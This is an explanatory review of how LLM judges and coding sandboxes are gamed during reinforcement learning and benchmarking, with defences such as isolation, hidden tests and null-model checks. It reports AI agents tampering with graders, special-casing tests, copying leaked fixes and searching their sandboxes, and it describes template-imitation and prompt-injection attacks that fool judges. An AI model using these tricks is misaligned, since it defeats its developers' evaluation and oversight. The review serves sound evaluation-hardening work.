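# Isolating LLM judges from the text they grade, compared with hardening code sandboxes

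## What sandbox hardening does for code, and what would correspond to it for a judge

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, receives a task and writes an answer. A grader gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The algorithm uses only this score, so behaviour that earns reward becomes more frequent even if nobody wanted it. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, use the same kinds of grader but don't adjust the model, so a weak grader makes both training and testing less reliable.

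For programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), builders of such tasks take a public code repository, find a bug that the maintainers fixed, and reset the files to just before the fix. The policy receives these files and a description of the bug. It works as an agent, reading and editing files and running commands over many steps, usually inside a container, a closed-off environment on a larger machine. When it stops, the surrounding software (the harness) runs tests that fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' fix. If the policy's code also passes, the policy earns the reward. Nobody has to read the code, so builders can produce such tasks by the thousand.

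Many things people want from a model have no such tests, so developers grade them with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the answer and returns a score, a preference or a pass/fail verdict. The harness combines the judge's instructions, the task, the grading criteria and the policy's answer into one prompt, sends it to the judge, and extracts the verdict from the reply. The criteria often form a rubric, a list of weighted statements that the judge checks against the answer. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) grades 60 software-engineering tasks this way, with a median of 22 criteria per task. Of the criteria that can fail an attempt outright, 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent's final report claims a check that the agent never ran. The judged text is everything the policy wrote that reaches the judge.

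A test runner executes the policy's program and compares its output with the expected output, so a comment praising the code has no effect on the comparison. An LLM judge reads the policy's answer as text, in the same prompt as its own instructions, and bases its verdict on that reading.

Either grader is vulnerable to reward hacking, which means gaining reward without doing the task as intended. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repository bugs. The benchmark's harness runs the tests in the same container as the submitted code. It first restores the known test files but leaves other files in place, including a kind of configuration file that the testing software loads automatically. Such a file can change every result to a pass before the harness reads it, so the score reaches 100%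 with no bug fixed. This is tampering, because the submission changes how the grading is carried out.

### The main hardening measures

Sandbox hardening restricts what a program under test can read, change or reach, so that it cannot interfere with its own grading. The most basic measure is for the harness to copy the agent's files out of its container and run the tests in an environment the agent never touched. Wang and colleagues show the risk of skipping this step with FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, where the agent and grader ran one after the other in the same sandbox. The harness read the final score from a file in a folder the agent could write to, so an agent could leave a winning score there in advance.

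If the agent and the grader must share an environment, designers can make the grader's files read-only or hide them from the agent. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this in *RewardHackingAgents* on machine-learning tasks in which an agent trains a model and a script computes its test score. Agents tried to alter how that score was computed or reported in about half of all episodes. Locking the evaluator eliminated the tampering but added a median 25–31% to the running time.

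Hidden tests address a different weakness. A policy that can read the tests can write code that satisfies only those tests. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) advises builders to copy the tests in only after the agent has finished, and cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which over 15% of tasks were open to reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that any pass is a cheat. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, since an honest programmer uses tests too. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but it did not stop agents from writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which is called special-casing.

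The answer can also leak, because a benchmark built from old bugs has its solutions on the public web and sometimes in the repository's own history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and the coding model Composer, measured this on SWE-bench Pro, a second benchmark of repository bugs. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max, and it classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix instead of deriving it. Cursor then removed the repository history before each run and blocked the network, except for an approved list of sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

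Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. This suggests that the model could have solved most of those tasks without this shortcut. The drop is only a proxy for the effect of leaks, because the sealed agents also lost web access for legitimate reading.

Sealing the environment stops a model from gaining anything by looking for the answer, but it may not stop the model from looking. Gui gave eight models 20 hard tasks from three large projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) with the network blocked and all later history removed. On 18 of the tasks, at least one model searched for the answer anyway, first in the repository's history, then in its raw storage, then across the whole disk, but none got past the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, made no such attempts, and Gui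 concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour. Jain's audit of the same model with web access suggests otherwise. Jain also notes that the frequency of attempts depends on the prompt, so neither result shows how the model behaves in general.

Safe parsing and failing closed are two further measures, and both concern how the grader handles the agent's output. Safe parsing means treating that output strictly as data. In AgentBench, a general agent benchmark, one grading script passed the agent's answer to a function that executes text as Python code, so code in the answer could control the grader. Wang and colleagues advise using a parser that recognises only data and checking its result against an expected format. Failing closed means treating anything unexpected as a failure. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an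 evaluator that does both. It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the required function, and compares each returned value with the expected one as plain text. A program that quits early to fake a success returns no value and fails. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, did not fail closed. Its wrapper caught every error raised during scoring and returned an empty score, which later steps did not treat as a failure.

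### How much hardening achieves

Most of this evidence concerns one measure at a time, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested several together. Its four families of six-step tasks are building a data pipeline, searching service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing records scattered over many files. Every task has an honest solution. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct result, and a separate rule-based check of the command and file-access log flags exploits, so one run can count as both correct and an exploit.

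The exploits fall into six categories:

- leakage, in which the agent takes the answer from files lying near the task;
- tampering with the grader or its settings;
- sequence manipulation, in which it fabricates the product of a step that it skipped;
- proxy gaming, in which it satisfies the output parser or a stand-in metric without the substance;
- special-casing of visible checks;
- denial of evaluation, in which it crashes or stalls the grader.

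In one leakage case, OpenAI's o3 had to filter a 50-megabyte log, a task that takes roughly eight tool calls. Instead, it used two calls to list the folder, find an index file left over from grading, and copy out the precomputed answer. Once that folder was gone, the same agent filtered the log.

Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but was then trained mainly to imitate examples, had a rate of 0.6%. Thaman reads this as strong evidence that heavy reinforcement learning is associated with more reward hacking, though the rest of the two models' later training also differed. All 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual rates are weak evidence about current models, and the comparison between the two environments is the more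 lasting result.

The baseline environment is modelled on common practice, with grading scripts in the workspace and leftover metadata beside the inputs. Thaman applied four defences to it, first one at a time and then together.

| Condition | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised file names or tokens in intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
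| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict parsing, protected files | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Together, the four defences cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points. Task success went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference well within chance. If the defences had worked independently, their combined effect would have left an exploit rate of about 1.3%, so they seem to complement one another rather than overlap.

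The remaining 0.8% is a lower bound, because the rules flag only the kinds of exploit that Thaman anticipated. Models also tend to use exploits more often as the work gets harder. On variants that required a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, with the same shortcuts available, no model's exploit rate fell and most rose clearly. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, though the latter increase is too small to be significant on its own.

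Thaman measured what models do when they come across a shortcut, while a group at UC Berkeley tested what a determined attacker could do to benchmarks already in use. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reported on an early round in April, in which the group's exploit agent scored at or near 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a task. The fuller study by Wang and colleagues covers ten benchmarks and introduces BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to map how a benchmark does its grading, scan the code for eight classes of flaw, and build an exploit. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only what a tested model could see and do. BenchJack found 219 flaws and produced a working exploit for every benchmark, with near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. These worst-case results show what the graders would accept,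 but not how often a model would find it unprompted.

After one round of patches to the benchmarks, the original exploits stopped working almost everywhere. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, only four benchmarks had their exploitable share cut by more than half. Those four already had good isolation and structured parsing, and three rounds of patching brought them all below 10%, with WebArena (web navigation) and OSWorld (desktop use) at zero. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained exploitable after the repairs. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone".

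BenchJack's eight classes include one for LLM judges, prompt injection, in which a model treats text supplied as data as if it were instructions. WebArena uses a judge for some tasks and pastes the agent's final answer into the judge's prompt word for word, with nothing to separate it from the criteria. A sentence in the answer about how to grade it therefore arrives looking like part of the benchmark's own guidance. The group's checklist for benchmark designers has five items on this:

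- enclose the agent's text in clear structural markers;
- strip or escape anything in it that resembles an instruction;
- make the judge reply in a fixed format;
- let it evaluate extracted features, such as specific claims, instead of whole transcripts;
- compare its scores with rule-based checks where possible.

Elsewhere the checklist recommends running an agent that gives only empty responses, a simple null model, to see whether any task awards it points.

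This advice has much less evidence behind it than the advice about containers. The study lists an LLM judge among the grading methods for only one of its ten benchmarks, WebArena, whose main flaws were leaked answers and loose string matching. Prompt injection was not the main flaw in any of the ten.

### What a sealed sandbox leaves untouched

Even if a designer adopts every measure so far, a patch that passes the hidden tests on a clean machine may still be wrong. Tests try a finite number of cases, and if none of them touches the behaviour that the patch gets wrong, the grader accepts the patch while running exactly as designed. Tampering requires access to the grading, and copying a leaked answer requires access to the answer, so removing that access prevents both. It doesn't prevent grader error, the failure described here, because that requires only a wrong answer that the tests miss.

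Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, estimated how common this is. For each of 49 usable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote source code patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass, and the project's own test runner checked whether they passed. At least one wrong patch passed on 14 tasks, or 28.5%. Nine of these tasks took one attempt, and the other five took more, after the model had seen why earlier patches failed. On R2E-Gym, a set of training tasks, a single attempt succeeded on 4 of 16. The samples are small, and the SWE-bench tasks come from only two of the benchmark's twelve repositories, so the percentages are rough estimates. A stronger attacker would presumably have found more wrong patches that pass.

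Rajan also asked whether the weak tests affect real scores. Across 134 model submissions, success was 14.1 points higher on the 14 tasks with weak tests than on the other 35, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings. The 95% interval is narrow, from 11.8 to 16.5, but it reflects variation between models, because all 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks. It doesn't account for the chance that the 14 tasks were easier in some way the ratings missed. The result is consistent with models benefiting from weak tests but doesn't prove that they do.

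Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct code. Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence of tests that pass incorrect solutions, which is the reverse of what it found. The OpenAI article recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks in that benchmark at about 30%.

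The remedy for grader error is a better grader, and code has an advantage here because tests can be run. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, and an LLM judge read each test to decide whether it would work. The judge approved repairs for 10 of 11 tasks. Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests, and six failed on the known correct solution. Some imported the wrong thing, and others asserted the opposite of what the function should do. The judge had reasoned sensibly about what each test would do, but the errors showed up only when the tests were run. In a second round, every new test had to pass on the correct solution before the judge saw it, and this check threw out 65 of 105.

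Judges make such errors on the policy's answers as well. In the study by Heiner and colleagues, three candidate judges agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did, but still disagreed on roughly one criterion in seven. The figure may overstate their agreement, because when all three judges agreed, the engineers saw the judges' verdict before giving their own.

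### Counterparts for a judge

*sudo L7* needs both kinds of protection because its judge is an agent that inspects and runs code in the container where the policy has just worked. Some of its safeguards are ordinary hardening. The harness copies the rubric in only after the policy's turn ends, stops any processes left running, and takes the grade from the judge's own output rather than from a file the policy could have edited. Other safeguards are needed only because the judge reads text. Tags mark off test output, in case the policy has made it look like part of the grading prompt, and the judge ignores instruction files left in the workspace. The appendix lists these measures but does not test them.

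The correspondence is weak where the grader receives the work it grades. A test runner can stay outside the container that runs the code and accept only values from it, but a judge has to read the answer itself. An answer that contains no instructions can still raise its score with persuasive claims about itself.

| Hardening measure for code | Counterpart for an LLM judge | How well it corresponds |
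|---|---|---|
| Container boundary: grade outside the agent's environment | Instruction separation: mark the judged text as data | Partly; the judge must still read the text |
| Read-only or unmounted grader files | Judge prompt and verdict kept where the policy cannot write | Closely |
| Input validation and safe parsing | Text cleaning and shortening | Partly; prose has no schema to check it against |
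| Hidden tests | Hidden rubric | Closely in form |
| No network and no later history | The same block on the policy while it works | No obvious counterpart at the judging step |
| Failing closed on crashes and missing output | No credit when the verdict is missing or malformed | No obvious counterpart when the judge returns a valid score for an empty or wrong answer |
| Recomputing the result by running it | – | No obvious counterpart where there is nothing to run |

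## Constant responses that won automatic benchmarks

A null model returns the same fixed response to every task without attempting any of them, so any score it earns above the minimum is a grading error. In 2024, researchers in Singapore used null models to match or beat the best real models on three public benchmarks that rely on an LLM judge.

### How the three benchmarks score

AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench use tasks with no single right answer. Each is a cheap substitute for Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, put the cost of an automatic run at $10 to $20 per model.

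AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge and compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The two answers appear in random order, and the judge outputs the label of the better one. The benchmark records the probability the judge gave to the tested model's label. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model exactly as good as the baseline gets 50%.

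Judges tend to prefer longer answers, which distorted the ranking. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that asking the baseline model for concise or for detailed answers moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy, length control, estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

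P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the model's overall strength relative to the baseline, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects this model's results. The last term adjusts for the instruction, where γ is its difficulty and ψ is the model's sensitivity to difficulty. Setting d to zero removes the length term, and averaging the resulting predictions gives the length-controlled win rate. With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same change of prompt. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

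Dubois and colleagues showed that the length correction can itself reward cheating. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Penalizing large values of the length coefficient φ lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

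Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 harder prompts, mostly technical, which Li and colleagues selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two submitted answers and picks one of five verdicts, ranging from the first being significantly better to the second being significantly better. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating strength from pairwise results, turns these into a win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

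MT-Bench scores each answer on its own instead of comparing it with another answer. The judge reads an answer to one of 80 questions, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10, and the benchmark averages the scores.

Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard-Auto and human rankings. Such figures come from models that try to answer the question, so they don't predict how the judge will score a response that makes no attempt.

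### The null-model study

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) took the position of a developer who wants a high ranking without a good model. This cheater can query the judge and knows the published template into which a benchmark inserts each task and answer, but can't see the judge's parameters or the test instructions. A single response therefore has to win on tasks that the cheater has never read.

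Zheng and colleagues first tried to persuade the judge. ChatGPT wrote responses that praised their own accuracy, relevance or compliance with the grading guidelines, and a few others were just commands to output a particular label. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compared them with real answers, these responses had win rates below 1%. The researchers also adapted three earlier attack methods to the null-model setting, including an automated search over ordinary words, and none had a win rate above 0.6%.

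A null response that imitated the judge's template reached a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. The template presents the instruction and the two answers as labelled fields, and it marks the end of each answer only with punctuation and headings, which an answer can also contain. The null response looked like the end of its own field followed by a new comparison, in which the task called for no output and the answers shown were empty. The judge misidentified where the submitted answer ended and evaluated the fake comparison instead of the real one.

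The rest depended on the order of the answers. When the null response came second, the judge received two identical empty answers and tended to pick the first, which the null response had labelled as its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already found this tendency, called position bias, in most LLM judges. When the null response came first, the other model's real answer appeared under the fake task and seemed not to follow it. Benchmarks vary the order to cancel out position bias, but this response could win in either position.

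Responses that copied more of the template scored much higher. A crude imitation got 16.9% and a fuller one got 38.8%, about half the score of the complete version. All three versions contained the same basic command to disregard what came before, so the difference in scores supports the explanation that the judge misread the structure of its prompt.

Zheng and colleagues then used an automated search to find a prefix of mostly meaningless text for the null response. The search changed the prefix at random and kept the changes that raised the judge's preference for that response. They ran the search on a public set of instructions, without using the test instructions. It needed at most ten public instructions and 384 steps for each of the three benchmarks.

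| Benchmark | Template imitation | With search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error, so it only tied with the best real model there. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an unverified community entry scored 78.5%, above the hand-written imitation but below the version with search.

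Length control raised the hand-written response's AlpacaEval score from 59.5% to 76.8% and the crudest imitation's from 5.8% to 16.9%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the hand-written response's gain to its short length. The regression raises the scores of short responses to compensate for their length, much as it did with the truncated GPT-4 answers. Correcting for length bias therefore gave extra credit to a response that was exploiting a different weakness.

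MT-Bench's judge sees only one answer at a time, so position bias can't have contributed to the score of 7.75, and confusion about where the answer ended was enough to produce it. Arena-Hard-Auto requires its judge to write its own answer first, but this didn't prevent the cheat because the version that scored 83.0% included replacement instructions without that step.

A benchmark could have caught these submissions by checking whether all the answers were identical, but the weakness would have remained, because the same text also works when a cheater appends it to real answers. When Zheng and colleagues appended it to answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate started high and passed 90% as the search went on. A null response is the harder case for an attacker because it gives the judge no good content to reward.

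### Other judges

The hand-written imitation did much worse with smaller, openly available judges. Its win rate was 2.9% with Llama-3-8B as the judge and only 0.4% with the larger Llama-3-70B. Search raised these rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. With two other small judges, Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B, search raised the win rates from below 1% to 99.9% and 95.3%. These searches ran for up to 8,192 steps, many more than for GPT-4, but needed no access to the test instructions.

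Zheng and colleagues suggest that the hand-written imitation worked less well on the smaller models because they follow instructions less well. Across the judges they compared, it worked better on those that followed instructions better. Accuracy as a judge doesn't explain the difference. Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority of human annotators on 68.8% of comparisons and GPT-4 on 69.2%, yet the imitation almost never worked on Llama-3-70B and usually worked on GPT-4. The trend covers only a few models from 2023 and 2024, and later training against injected instructions may have changed it.

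A response that fools one judge may fail on another. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the responses tuned for GPT-4, the hand-written one fell from 76.8% to 13.5% and the one with search from 86.5% to 0.4%. Search had apparently found quirks specific to GPT-4. This suggests also grading with a different model, although the study didn't test a response built to fool two judges at once.

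### The defences they tried

One possible defence is to keep the real template private. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the AlpacaEval template in four ways, ran the search on only the reworded versions, and tried the result on the official template. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, the cheat reached 92.1%, compared with 95.4% when the search used the official template. The rewordings kept the headings, the field names and the two labels. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the wording achieves little when the layout is known, but it did not test a secret layout.

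They also tried a filter based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Random-looking attack text usually scores high. The filter used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure perplexity in windows of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). To avoid rejecting honest work, the researchers set the threshold at the highest value found in the baseline model's answers. The hand-written imitation consists of ordinary headings and sentences, so it stayed below the threshold and kept its 76.8% win rate.

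Two other defences lowered the score. Adding a line to the judge's prompt that told it to prioritise the first instruction cut the win rate from 76.8% to 62.5%, which would still have beaten every verified model. Randomly altering characters in the text worked much better. Inserting or swapping characters at a rate of 20% brought the null model to about zero, while altering contiguous stretches left it at 28.9%. But this defence makes the benchmark useless for its original purpose, since altering just 1.25% of the characters in honest answers from GPT-4o also cut their win rate to nearly zero. The judge was presumably comparing damaged text with an intact baseline.

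None of these defences stops an answer from closing its own field. Preventing that would mean escaping the punctuation or marking the boundary in a way an answer can't reproduce, and the study didn't test either.

### How far the result reaches

The study shows that a widely used judge could give top scores to a response with no content, and that order swapping and length control didn't prevent it. It doesn't show that models find such responses by themselves. People designed the imitation for one judge, released in November 2023, whose template they could see. Later work found policies learning related tricks in training. Some gave near-empty answers that judges accepted, and one found in 2026 scored highly on the newer Arena-Hard-V2.

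There appears to be no published rerun of the study on judges from 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known whether the same imitation would fool a current model. The nearest evidence concerns related weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes accept constant, near-empty answers as correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures position bias in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by showing them each pair in both orders. Position bias is one of the mechanism's two parts, but the audit doesn't test the other, confusion over boundaries, which accounted for most of the imitation's success.

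### Null agents on tests without a judge

A null model can also score well when no language model does the grading. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a clear case in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, must follow a company's rules, and can change database records. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text.

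Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking, apply the rule and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, but so does doing nothing, so an agent that returns immediately passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set. On the airline set, the do-nothing agent's 38% beat the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. τ-bench can require an agent to succeed on every one of several attempts, which penalises unreliable agents but not one that does nothing, because it gets the same result each time.

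A second trivial agent printed the entire database in its reply. On some tasks the required text is a database entry or something as short as a single digit, and the grader checks only that the text appears somewhere in the reply. This agent scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on retail.

Neither agent tampered with anything or confused the grader, so this is grader error, like a weak test suite passing a wrong patch. The AlpacaEval cheat, in contrast, changed how the judge interpreted its task. Isolating τ-bench's grader more strictly would not reduce the 38%, but requiring evidence that the agent had looked up the booking and explained the refusal would remove most of it.

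WebArena, the web-navigation benchmark, had a similar fault in the part graded by an LLM judge. The judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A", and an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the tasks. The judge also made obvious errors on non-empty answers. In one task, it accepted an answer giving two legs of 45 and 8 minutes, a total of 53 minutes, when the correct travel time was 63 minutes.

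### Null responses as a routine check

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether only agents with the ability being tested can pass a task, another whether a pass means the agent succeeded, and a third whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. Under the checklist, developers who use LLM judges should provide evidence of the judges' accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people, and should design them to resist adversarial input. Developers should also publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, met this requirement, by including the results of a plain search engine. The checklist includes an example of good reporting for BIRD, a database-query benchmark, in which the do-nothing agent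 scores 0%.

The check is attractive because the right result is known in advance. An empty answer to a question that needs one should fail, so nobody has to label it, as they would a real answer, to measure the judge's accuracy. At the prices Li and colleagues give, a full run on any of the three chat benchmarks costs no more than $20. The check works for a judge, a test suite or a combination, as long as the null response passes through the whole grading process, including the step that extracts the verdict.

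That last step can fail separately. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) extends the idea from null responses to synthetic answers with known correct scores, and measures how often a judge returns the correct score. In preliminary runs on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 frequently gave a score that didn't match its own written reasoning, so reading its explanations would not have been enough to tell what score the harness recorded. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 for AgentHarm instead.

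If a constant response scores above the floor, developers should check the individual tasks. When doing nothing is sometimes the right action, as on τ-bench, a real agent has to beat the null score, and developers should report that score beside the other results. In a pairwise benchmark the floor is close to 0%, not 50%, because a score of 50% means matching a strong baseline.

A low score for a null response is much weaker evidence about a judge than a high one. AlpacaEval's judge gave empty and self-praising answers win rates below 1%, so it would have passed a routine check that used only those. It failed only when the response copied its template. Llama-3-8B, used as the judge, would have passed even with that response and failed only after a search for a stronger one. A useful set of null responses therefore includes at least an empty one, a generic one, one that praises itself and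 one that imitates the prompt's layout. Developers need to repeat the check whenever they change the judge or the template.

Testing a benchmark with a constant response finds only flaws that a response can exploit while ignoring the task. An agent that submitted nothing would have correctly failed SWE-bench Verified, and Zhu and colleagues recorded no implementation vulnerabilities in it, but the Berkeley audit later found a way to tamper with its test run.

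Checking whether a null response earns credit matters more before training than before a leaderboard opens. Developers can correct a misleading benchmark score later, but in reinforcement learning, that credit can teach the policy to do no work.

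## Empty answers that policies discover during training

People wrote the null models that beat AlpacaEval's judge, but a policy can also find such an answer by itself. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a failed training run in which this happened.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. For each of 30,000 questions, the judge received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, so it only had to compare the two answers and reply yes or no. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and became openers such as "Solution", which announce an answer without giving one. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were just "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of all its answers.

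A policy samples its answers at random, so occasionally one stops after the opening words. If the judge accepts that answer, training reinforces it. Nobody had to design an attack for this to happen, and the policy needed no information about the judge.

### How often judges accept an opener

The researchers then tested ten constant responses on five sets of questions. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers in four languages. The table gives the false-positive rate for "Thought process:", which is the share of questions on which the judge accepted it as correct.

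| Judge | Mixed subjects | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder maths) | AIME (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73.0% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.7% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks almost immune on the mixed-subject questions, but it accepted the same words on about a third of the AIME problems and a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems. A low rate on one set of questions is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect this problem either. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

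Oddly, the 72B model did much worse than the 7B model. The researchers suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the policy's answer. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate over the ten responses fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges often need the question on that set anyway, to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

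Removing the question isn't reliable even in mathematics. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, also withheld the question from several judges, using a differently worded prompt and different problems. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, compared with at most 12% on the three maths sets in the earlier test.

Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

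### Retraining the judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* addressed the failure by training judges on examples of it. The researchers added 20,000 truncated answers to an existing set of 160,000 graded ones. To make them, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually just restates the task, and labelled it wrong. They checked that the combined set contained none of the ten test responses, then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on it. The 7B model accepted the test responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and it agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did.

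Most of this improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. A judge that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same 7B model, without the truncated answers, already averaged 1.1%. The untrained model averaged 12.6%, though with a different prompt. The truncated answers mainly lowered the worst case, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Training on truncated answers helped much less against new responses. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested both judges with a large set of other short strings and counted a question as a failure if any of the strings fooled the judge. The judge trained on truncated answers failed on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the dataset, and the judge trained without them failed on 2% to 11%.

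A better test is to use a retrained judge as the reward. Li, Wu and Liu did this with a different judge, Qwen3-30B, which they fine-tuned to reject short responses that had fooled it. They then trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on MATH problems with either the original or the retrained judge. Five of ten runs collapsed with the original judge, meaning that it accepted at least 200 wrong answers, and none collapsed with the retrained judge. On GSM8K, the figures were three of ten and none.

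The policy wasn't shown any exploits, yet 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. Retraining the judge cut the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74. On MATH, the share of rewarded answers that were correct rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The policy's answers still shrank to under 30 words in two of the ten runs with the retrained judge, so retraining didn't prevent every kind of degeneration.

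A larger policy still exploited the original judge, but less. In three runs with a 7B policy, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong answers, and about 85% of the rewarded answers were correct. A different judge, built specifically to check answers, failed in all five of its runs because when a solution broke off before reaching an answer, it made one up and approved it.

### Why the judge's accuracy is a poor guide

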